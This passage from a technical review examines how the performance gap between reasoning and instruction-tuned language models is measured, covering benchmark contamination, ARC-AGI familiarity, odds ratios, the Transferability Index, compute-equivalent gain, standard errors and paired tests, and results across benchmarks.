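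Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Accuracy after training depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 and Llama. This suggests random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour even when the training prompts contain no real question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and update limits.

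The dispute also affects a test for contamination. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards, saw no improvement on their benchmarks and took this as evidence that the benchmarks had not leaked. But OLMo 2 had also shown little response to random rewards, so the test may not detect leaks in this model family. A gain from random rewards does not necessarily mean a leak either, so a 20-point gain by a Qwen model on MATH500 is, on its own, poor evidence of contamination or better reasoning.

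### Does contamination cancel out?

Two models built on the same base saw the same leaked questions in pretraining, so it's tempting to assume that the leak drops out of the gap between them. Suppose contamination raises the reasoning model's score by $c_R$ and the instruct model's by $c_I$. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (c_R - c_I)$$

and the leak cancels only if the two effects are equal. Equal exposure doesn't guarantee that.

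Reasoning training may make memorised answers easier to retrieve. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with uninformative rewards. On MATH500, the model had become more confident of the correct answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo 2 became worse at both. When the researchers restored Qwen's original weights in part of layers 18–20, its accuracy on the MATH500 questions it had newly learned to answer fell from 98% to 86%, while its accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

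Yan and colleagues also built a detector for signs of memorisation and weakened the relevant neurons whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It never fired on the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench. These numbers probably overstate the role of memorisation. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but genuine learning would produce the same pattern. They also treated MinervaMath as one of two contaminated tests, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its questions when given the first 60% of the text. The experiments also used uninformative rewards, and ordinary RLVR may rely less on memory.

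Contamination can also make the measured gap smaller than the true one. A model that has memorised the answer to a hard problem may be able to give it without any working. This helps the instruct model on problems it could not otherwise solve, whereas the reasoning model might have solved them anyway. In that case, $c_I$ is larger than $c_R$.

Post-training can also expose only one model in the pair to test data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The leak seems to have helped the model little, since it still scored only 37% on ZebraLogic.

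*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding test questions to supervised fine-tuning easily inflated scores, whereas adding them to a short run of reinforcement learning made no significant difference compared with clean data. Contamination is therefore a greater worry for distilled reasoning models, which learn by imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning after contaminated fine-tuning also made the contamination harder to detect. Most detection methods rely on a difference between the probabilities a model assigns to familiar and unfamiliar text, and that difference shrank as training continued, without any sign that the model had forgotten the questions.

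### How the ARC-AGI tasks became familiar

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI tasks, published in 2019, so that nobody could prepare for them. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. ARC-AGI-2, published in 2025, has harder tasks in the same format.

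By late 2025, the ARC format was no longer new to at least one leading model. ARC Prize sends the grids as arrays of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. But in its reasoning on one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. They say they can't tell how much this helped, or whether Google included the data deliberately. The model could have learned the colour code from the public tasks, which had been online for six years, without knowing the rule of any private task.

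The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could overfit even to private tasks. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the range of possible tasks so densely that a private puzzle is likely to resemble one of them. The report claims that this has happened with leading reasoning models, by accident or design, but its only direct evidence is the colour code. Synthetic puzzles can certainly help, as the winning team in the 2025 competition relied heavily on them.

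Such a procedure would also distort comparisons between a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. It trains on long reasoning, so a developer would naturally apply it only to the reasoning model, and the gap on ARC would then partly measure practice. This risk grows with time, so an ARC-AGI-1 result for o1 in 2024 is better evidence about performance on novel tasks than the same result for a model from late 2025.

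ARC Prize responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. To test whether two games are different enough, the designers write a separate program to solve each game, then look for a single program that solves both. If the single program is no more than half the combined length of the other two, the games are too similar. For example, two games with 200-line solutions would be too similar if a program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both.

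This test compares the games with one another, not with a developer's training data. The report recommends that private tasks also differ in kind from the public examples. Developers could still train models on grid games they generate themselves, so readers of ARC-AGI-3 scores will need to pay the same attention to dates.

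## How is the gap turned into a number?

Researchers can express the reasoning gap in percentage points, as a relative gain, as a change in odds, or as the extra training compute that would produce the same improvement. The same results can rank differently depending on the measure, and all of these measures can be misleading when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

### Points, relative gain and odds

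With the reasoning and instruct scores $S_R$ and $S_I$ written as fractions, the three simplest measures are

$$\text{gap in points} = 100\,(S_R - S_I) \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{S_R - S_I}{S_I} \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{S_R/(1-S_R)}{S_I/(1-S_I)}$$

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that scores 75% has odds of 3. The table shows all three measures for some results from earlier sections and for two invented ones.

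| Change in score | Points | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% → 63% (Qwen3-8B, 2024 AIME) | 39 | 163% | 5.4 |
| 90% → 97% (invented) | 7 | 8% | 3.6 |
| 2% → 10% (invented) | 8 | 400% | 5.4 |
| 70.3% → 92.3% (Qwen3-235B, separate models, 2025 AIME) | 22.0 | 31% | 5.1 |
| 51.8% → 74.1% (same models, LiveCodeBench) | 22.3 | 43% | 2.7 |

Percentage points are the easiest to interpret, because a gap of 7 points means 7 more correct answers per hundred questions. But they make improvements near the top of the scale look small. The rise from 90% to 97% is only 7 points but removes 70% of the errors, while the rise from 24% to 63% is 39 points and removes about half.

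Relative gain has the opposite weakness. When the baseline score on a hard test is close to zero, two or three extra correct answers can look like a major improvement.

The odds ratio treats scores near 0% and scores near 100% the same way. The table has two 22-point gaps, but the odds rose about fivefold in mathematics and less than threefold in programming. However, few readers have a feel for odds, and the ratio has no usable value if either model scores exactly 0% or 100%.

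The right average for odds ratios is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. A model that quadruples the odds on one test and quarters them on another has made no progress overall. The geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is accordingly 1, while the ordinary average is 2.1. Hu and colleagues used the ordinary average across their 18 models and reported 3.10 for subjects in the reinforcement learning data and 1.32 for other subjects. The geometric means are about 1.40 and 0.92. The 0.92 indicates a slight decline on unseen subjects instead of an improvement, which agrees with the average loss of 3.19 points that they also reported.

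### Ceilings and floors

Suppose reasoning multiplies the odds of success by 5.4 on every test. If the instruct model scores 24%, the reasoning model scores 63%, a gap of 39 points. If the instruct model scores 90%, the reasoning model scores 98%, and the gap is only 8 points. If the instruct model scores 2%, the reasoning model scores 10%, and the gap is also 8 points.

Unfamiliar tasks are often harder as well, and difficulty alone can change the gap. If the gap shrinks from 39 points on contest mathematics to 8 on a new puzzle, the reasoning training may have failed to transfer, or the puzzle may be so hard that both models fail most of the time. A ceiling effect causes the reverse error: when both models score above 90% on a familiar test, the gap there is small, so the gap on a harder, unfamiliar test looks large by comparison.

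On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing, which is about 25% on GPQA because each question has four options. The two Qwen3-4B students in *Path-Lock Expert* scored 30.3% and 31.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Both scores are so close to the floor that the lack of a gap is weak evidence about whether long reasoning helps with science. Both students may have known too little science to benefit from it.

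### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a single number for how far a gain in mathematics carries over to other subjects. They start with the average relative gain over the benchmarks in a group $g$:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{T_b}{U_b} - 1\right)$$

Here $T_b$ and $U_b$ are the scores of the trained model and its base model on benchmark $b$, and $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in the group. The Transferability Index for other reasoning tasks is then

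$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}} \times 100\%$$

An index of 100% means the average relative gain was as large outside mathematics as within it. A negative index normally means the model improved at mathematics and got worse elsewhere. A second index makes the same comparison for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

The index can give bizarre results. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in several ways. One version, the "no-think" model, learned to imitate answers that a larger model had written with thinking turned off. Its scores in the October 2025 version of the paper were as follows:

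| Benchmark | Base | No-think model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 13.0 | 16.0 | +0.23 |
| 2025 AIME | 9.3 | 13.0 | +0.40 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | +0.28 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 22.7 | −0.19 |
| *Average, mathematics* | | | *+0.18* |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | +0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | −0.21 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | +5.48 |
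| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 35.0 | −0.07 |
| *Average, other reasoning* | | | *+1.34* |

The published index of 741.5% is 1.34 divided by 0.18, calculated before those two figures were rounded. Taken literally, it means that training on mathematics helped this model more than seven times as much in other subjects as in mathematics. But almost all of the average gain comes from ACPBench, and the model got worse on two of the four other benchmarks. Without ACPBench, the index is about −25%.

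Better planning probably doesn't explain all of the ACPBench gain. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would score above 10.7% on any such test with fewer than ten options. More likely, the grading program couldn't read many of the base model's answers, which is a common problem with base models.

The small denominator also inflates the index, so a model that learns less from its mathematics training can score higher. The AIME gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points amount to about one extra problem on each 30-problem paper. If the model had gained nothing on either paper, its average mathematics gain would have fallen to 0.02 and its index would have risen to about 5,800%.

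Huan and colleagues also trained a "think" model to imitate long reasoning, and another by reinforcement learning. Recalculating the index from their scores gives this comparison:

| Version of Qwen3-14B-Base | Published index | Recalculated | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no-think | 741.5% | 741.5% | −25% |
| Imitation, think | 68.6% | 86% | −1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 84% | 15% |

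Removing one benchmark reverses the recalculated ranking of the three models. The think model's published figure is identical to its ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. But the advantage of reinforcement learning in this experiment doesn't depend on the index. On the three benchmarks other than ACPBench, the model trained with reinforcement learning gained an average of 9.5 points over the base, while the think model gained 0.9 and the no-think model lost 0.9.

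The index is no more stable across the existing models that Huan and colleagues tested. Three models from the SimpleRL project, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, had indices of 93.7%, 10.0% and 59.9%. The dip at 7 billion may reflect a real difference between the models, but a ratio of two averages, each sensitive to low baselines, can easily produce such jumps by itself.

### Compute-equivalent gain

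The research group Epoch AI took a different approach in 2025. It asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores and estimates of training compute for a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve $f$ that predicts the score from the compute.
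3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the compute that went into the non-reasoning model.

If $C_I$ is the non-reasoning model's training compute, then

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(S_R)}{C_I}$$

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training raised o1's score on GPQA Diamond over GPT-4o's by about as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have, though it probably added less than 20% to the compute actually used. Estimates for other pairs of models and for two mathematics tests ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

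The measure is closely related to the odds ratio. Suppose $f$ is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, with steepness $b$, and passes through the non-reasoning model's own score. Then

$$\ln(\text{CEG}) = \frac{\ln(\text{odds ratio})}{b}$$

An odds ratio of 5.4 is a gain of 5.4x if $b = 1$, but 29x if $b = 0.5$. The estimated gain depends heavily on $b$, the steepness of a curve that Epoch AI fitted to a handful of models. For Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, Epoch AI had too few data points to fit a curve.

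Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer, so the gain combines the effects of training and longer answers. The model pairs are also partly guesswork. For example, Epoch AI treats GPT-4o as the starting point for o3, but OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. Contaminated benchmarks and improvements in pretraining could also distort the curve.

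Using compute as a common unit should help in comparing familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones, but each benchmark needs its own curve of non-reasoning models' scores against compute. If all of these models score close to zero on a new kind of puzzle, the curve is flat and can't be used to convert a reasoning model's score into an amount of compute, so the measure is least usable on the tasks that would reveal the most about transfer.

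### The difference between two gaps

None of these measures answers the question of transfer when applied to a single test. A 10-point gap on new puzzles could be the whole of a 10-point advantage or a quarter of a 40-point one. The quantity to estimate is the gap on familiar tasks minus the gap on unfamiliar ones:

$$D = (S_R - S_I)_{\text{familiar}} - (S_R - S_I)_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

If $D$ is zero, the advantage carries over in full. If $D$ equals the familiar gap, none of it does. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

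$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{familiar}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{unfamiliar}}^2}$$

where the terms under the root are the standard errors of the two gaps. This holds when the two sets of questions are independent.

Ceilings and floors can change the sign of $D$. Suppose that reasoning raises the score from 90% to 98% on a familiar test and from 50% to 65% on an unfamiliar one. In points, $D$ is 8 − 15 = −7, so reasoning seems to help more on the unfamiliar test. But the odds ratios are 5.4 for the familiar test and 1.9 for the unfamiliar one, so on that scale it seems to help more on the familiar test. Neither scale is the correct one, so a researcher should trust the direction of the result only if it is the same on both. Choosing tests on which the instruct model scores about the same, well away from 0% and 100%, can reduce the problem.

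Hu and colleagues calculated a version of $D$ for each of their 18 models, comparing each with the model its reinforcement learning started from. The average was 6.07 points, so gains were larger on average for subjects in the training data, but individual values ran from −21 to +53. (The paper prints the lowest value, for Thespis-Llama-3.1-8B, as −2.13, but subtracting the model's two gains gives −21.28, which also reproduces the average.) If we treat the 18 models as a random sample, the average has a standard error of about 4.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +15.

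On this evidence alone, the average difference could be due to chance. The interval is also probably too narrow, because several of the models share a starting point and so are not independent.

### Sampling error on a small test

A test contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model answers each of $n$ questions once and scores $S$, the standard error is

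$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

For a score of 60% on the AIME's 30 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 30} = 0.089$, or about 9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 42% to 78%. Two models that score 50% and 60% on these problems are therefore hard to tell apart.

The formula fails when a model solves all of the problems or none of them. A model that solves all 30 problems gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never miss one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that allows for small samples. For 30 correct answers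 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. For no correct answers out of 120, the size of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, it runs from 0% to 3%.

Published error bars are often too small or missing. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, points out that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

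### Asking each question several times

Part of the error comes from the choice of questions, and part from the randomness of the model's answers. Averaging $K$ answers to each question reduces only the second part. In Miller's notation,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, which varies from question to question, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to question $i$.

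If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\text{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$. On 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per problem and 5.6 with 16. Even with unlimited answers it would be 5.3, because there are only 30 problems. A researcher who treats 16 answers to each of 30 problems as 480 separate questions gets a standard error of about 2 points, which is far too small.

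Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. On a true-or-false test, for example, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may start to get the first right every time and the second wrong every time.

### Pairing by item

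When both models answer the same questions, it is better to subtract their scores question by question. Some questions are hard for both models, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If $d_i$ is the reasoning model's score on question $i$ minus the instruct model's, the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. In terms of the two models' own standard errors,

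$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}^2 = \text{SE}_R^2 + \text{SE}_I^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_R\,\text{SE}_I$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their scores across questions. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the error.

In an invented example, a reasoning model solves 18 of 30 problems and an instruct model solves 12. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 12.6 points if the results are not paired by problem. If the reasoning model solved every problem that the instruct model did, plus six more, pairing reduces the standard error to 7.3 points. A sign test gives a 3% probability that a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 6 to 0.

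Now suppose that only the reasoning model solved ten of the problems and only the instruct model solved four. The scores are the same as before, but the standard error is 11.9 points and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 18%. Published averages can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to release results for each question.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many thousands of pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming exercises, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if only their overall scores are compared. Pairing, which compares the models exercise by exercise, lowers this to 8 points. Averaging over many answers to each exercise as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

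Wang also offers a rule of thumb for results published without question-level data. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule, a gap on a single AIME paper must be roughly 18 points to be significant. The rule comes from pairs of models with fairly similar scores, so it may fit a reasoning and an instruct model less well, particularly if reasoning helps greatly on some questions and hurts on others.

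### How many questions are needed?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of size $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_R^2/K + \sigma_I^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' chances of success. $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ are the variances of each model's answers to the same question, averaged across questions. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the two $z$ values sum to 2.8.

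In one example, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success and sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which reduces the number to about 727. The example also ignores randomness in the answers, which is realistic only when a researcher can read the answer probabilities directly, without any written reasoning. If each model writes one answer per question, the number rises to about 3,600.

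With the corrected $\omega^2$ and the same even spread of difficulty, the smallest detectable gaps on some common test sizes are:

| Questions | Example | One answer each | Ten answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year's AIME | 33 points | 17 points |
| 120 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 17 points | 9 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 13 points | 7 points |
| 500 | MATH500 | 8 points | 4 points |

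These figures are rough because real tests don't have evenly spread difficulty. If two tests have the same number of questions and similar variances, detecting a difference between their gaps takes twice as many questions per test as detecting a single gap of the same size. This is because the variance of $D$ is twice that of one gap.

### Puzzles made from the same template

Puzzles generated from the same template are not independent, so a program that generates puzzles does not necessarily solve the problem of small tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small Qwen mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school word problems into templates and fills in new details. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points.

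A textbook formula explains most of the increase. If each template supplies $m$ problems and $\rho$ is the correlation between problems from the same template, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74. With $m = 10$, the factor is 7.7, so 100 such problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

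The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project, where the typical $\rho$ was about 0.03. Qiu measured the effect on individual models' scores, and the effect on the gap between two models could be smaller if a hard template is equally hard for both. For a set of new puzzles, the number of distinct rules or templates is still a better guide to precision than the number of puzzles.

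Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as a unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. But Bowyer and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable when there are only a few groups.

### The stratified test

Hu and colleagues combined results from benchmarks of very different sizes and difficulty by weighting each benchmark by its number of answers. The 2024 AIME, with 30 problems and 16 runs, counted for 480 answers, almost as many as the 500 problems of MATH500.

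To test for significance, they used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. For each benchmark, it compares the trained model's number of correct answers with the number expected if both models were equally accurate. It adds up these differences and checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce. Comparing the models within each benchmark prevents easy and hard tests from being mixed together. The test also yields a common odds ratio,

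$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t\, A_t (1 - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t\, B_t (1 - A_t)}$$

where benchmark $t$ has $N_t$ questions and $R_t$ runs, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the scores of the trained and starting models.

Hu and colleagues applied the test as if the two models had answered different questions, which usually understates the statistical significance of the gap. They also counted repeated answers to one question as separate evidence, which overstates it, especially in mathematics, where the AIME and another small contest were each run 16 times. Averaging the repeated answers first and then comparing the models question by question within each benchmark would avoid both errors.

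Even a suitable test can't make up for a poor comparison. In *Path-Lock Expert*, the gap between the two students was 17.3 points on the 2024 AIME and −0.7 on GPQA-Diamond. If mathematics counts as familiar and science as unfamiliar, $D$ is 18 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, with one answer per question, its standard error is about 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 34. The difference is just significant, but because both students scored close to chance on GPQA-Diamond, it is weak evidence that reasoning helped only in mathematics.

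## How does the gain vary across ordinary benchmarks?

On established benchmarks, reasoning-tuned models gain most on problems that take many steps, such as contest mathematics and programming. They gain little on general knowledge and common sense, and they do worse than instruction-tuned models on a few tests. An unfamiliar task that mainly requires recall would therefore show a small gap even if the benefits of reasoning training carried over in full.

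### A controlled comparison

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, trained pairs of student models that differed only in the kind of answer they imitated. The teacher, the original hybrid Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered each prompt once with thinking on and once with thinking off. This produced 1.6 million pairs of answers, about 1.3 million on a general mix of subjects and the rest on mathematics. The students were five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

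One prompt is to count the integer solutions to $xyz = 2003$. Both answers reach 12, but the direct answer is 2,806 characters long and the reasoning answer is 26,747. The direct answer also works through numbered steps, so on mathematics the study compares long working with short working.

The researchers tested the students on 12 benchmarks in four groups. These are the results for students trained on the general mix:

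| Group | Benchmarks | Effect of training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | GSM8K, MATH500, AIME | 3B reasoning student close to or level with the 14B direct student |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | AQuA-RAT, mathematics questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro | Same |
| General, open-ended | SQuAD and CoQA (reading), IFEval (following exact instructions) | Same |
| General, multiple choice | WinoGrande and OpenBookQA (common sense), miscellaneous MMLU questions | Small or inconsistent gains; direct training competitive below 1.5B |

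The multiple-choice format may limit the benefit. When Boizard and colleagues varied the share of reasoning examples in the training data, accuracy stopped rising at 25% on general multiple-choice tests and at 75% on multiple-choice mathematics, but kept rising up to 100% on open-ended tests. The format can't be the whole reason for the weak result in the last row, though, because multiple-choice mathematics improved.

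A reasoning student also used about 7 times as much computation per answer as a direct student of the same size on open-ended tasks, and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice tests. A 3B model that uses 7 times its usual computation needs roughly as much as a 21B model answering directly, so the 14B direct student reaches the same accuracy with less computation.

A model was on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the study was more accurate and also took less compute to run. Direct students were on the frontier at every size. Reasoning students approached it only at larger sizes, particularly above 7B, where the direct students' scores were levelling off. When the researchers measured training compute instead, students trained only on reasoning never reached the frontier, but some trained on a mixture did.

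The study has two main limits. The students learned only by imitation, without RLVR. The researchers also graded the answers with a large language model that saw only the end of each one. That is usually enough to check a final number, but IFEval includes instructions such as avoiding commas or staying under a word limit, which a grader can't check without the full text. IFEval is one of only three tests in the general open-ended group, so the gain in that group is less certain than the gain in mathematics.

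### A released pair

In July 2025, Alibaba replaced its hybrid model with two separate ones, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. They show a similar pattern at a much larger scale. The scores below are from their model cards, and the odds ratios are calculated from those scores.

| Area | Test | Instruct | Thinking | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
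| Mathematics | 2025 AIME | 70.3 | 92.3 | +22.0 | 5.1 |
| Mathematics | HMMT 2025 | 55.4 | 83.9 | +28.5 | 4.2 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v6 | 51.8 | 74.1 | +22.3 | 2.7 |
| Science | GPQA | 77.5 | 81.1 | +3.6 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge | SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 62.6 | 64.9 | +2.3 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 84.4 | +1.4 | 1.1 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 88.7 | 87.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
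| Tool use | BFCL-v3 | 70.9 | 71.9 | +1.0 | 1.1 |
| Tool use | TAU2-Retail | 74.6 | 71.9 | −2.7 | 0.9 |
| Tool use | TAU2-Telecom | 32.5 | 45.6 | +13.1 | 1.7 |

The gaps in mathematics and programming are more than 20 points, while those in science and knowledge are under 4. The IFEval difference is small enough to be due to chance. Results on tool use are mixed. The TAU2 tests have only 114 tasks each, so the 2.7-point loss on TAU2-Retail amounts to three tasks. Any reasoning training the instruct model received would make all of these gaps smaller.

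The first reasoning models showed a similar pattern. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 44.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but that people did not prefer its answers on some natural-language tasks.

### Twenty-five models with thinking on and off

More recent comparisons mostly test one hybrid model with thinking on and off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested 25 models on PatternEval, a set of 2,415 questions about images. The questions cover perception, reading text and charts, and reasoning with outside knowledge. Turning thinking on raised accuracy for 24 of the 25 models, with a median gain of 6.4 points. Three of those gains were under one point, too small to distinguish from chance.

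The researchers chose the questions partly because models had answered them poorly with thinking off. This probably makes the gains larger than they would be on an ordinary sample.

They also had a second model check the visible answers for leaked working. A selection of the results:

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Gain from thinking (points) | Answers with leaked working, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
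| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | +15.7 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.7% | +13.6 | 2.1% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 70.4% | +13.1 | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1% | +6.6 | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.0% | +7.0 | 25.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.5% | +6.7 | 47.4% |
| Mimo-v2.5 | 55.0% | +0.4 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 25.2% | −2.1 | 32.2% |

Models that leaked little working tended to gain more. Across the full set, the five models with leakage below 10% gained 11.5 points on average, and the other 20 gained 4.9. Leakage shrinks the gap between modes, so it would produce this pattern. But all five low-leakage models come from OpenAI or ByteDance, so other differences between developers could also explain it.

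The only model that got worse, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested. That fits the finding by Boizard and colleagues that very small student models benefit least reliably from reasoning. Above that size, the gain was 6.4 points for the 4B model, 9.1 for the 9B and 5.0 for the 27B, so it did not grow steadily with size.

### Visual games

Thinking helped much more on some visual puzzles. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) combines 1,000 generated questions from 18 simple games with 400 questions about real images and video. In one game, Rush Exit, the model has to slide vehicles aside so that a target vehicle can leave the board in the fewest possible moves. In another, KeyPath Quest, it has to collect keys and find the shortest route through a maze, and one sample answer is 46 moves long.

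The researchers tested four models with thinking on and off, and all four did better with it on. Qwen3.5-2B gained 6.2 points, Step3-VL-10B gained 6.0 and Gemma4-31B gained 11.1. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 28.3% to 69.8%, a gain of 41.5 points.

The test conditions help explain the large gain. The prompt ended with "Answer directly. Do not explain your reasoning." With thinking off, a model that obeyed had to give a complete route without first writing out any reasoning. The games also gave no partial credit, so a long route with one illegal move scored zero. These conditions limit leakage, but they also produce a weaker baseline than a user would get by letting the model explain itself.

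Liu and colleagues report the effect of thinking only for the whole benchmark, so we can't tell how much came from planning and how much from perception. Their failure examples suggest that thinking helps less with perception. In Block Counting, which shows a pile of cubes, models sometimes misread how the pile was built before they began to count, and more careful counting can't correct that mistake.

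### Counting letters and spotting palindromes

Language models have difficulty with tasks about individual characters because one token often contains several letters. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10. The model receives the word as three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared". Spelling it out one letter at a time should help, so one might expect a clear benefit from thinking.

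Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found no such benefit in Qwen3.6-27B. The prompts for the following results included four examples:

| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Say whether a string contains a given letter | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Find the longest string in a list | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Say whether a string is a palindrome | 95.2% | 88.6% |
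| Count the edits needed to turn one string into another | 32.8% | 29.8% |
| Copy the text between two character positions in a long document | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the palindrome result shows a substantial difference. The published figures imply that the model classified 55 of the 800 strings correctly only with thinking off, and 2 correctly only with it on. Nearly all the extra errors with thinking on were palindromes that the model rejected. It rejected 91 of the 400 palindromes with thinking on, compared with 37 with it off.

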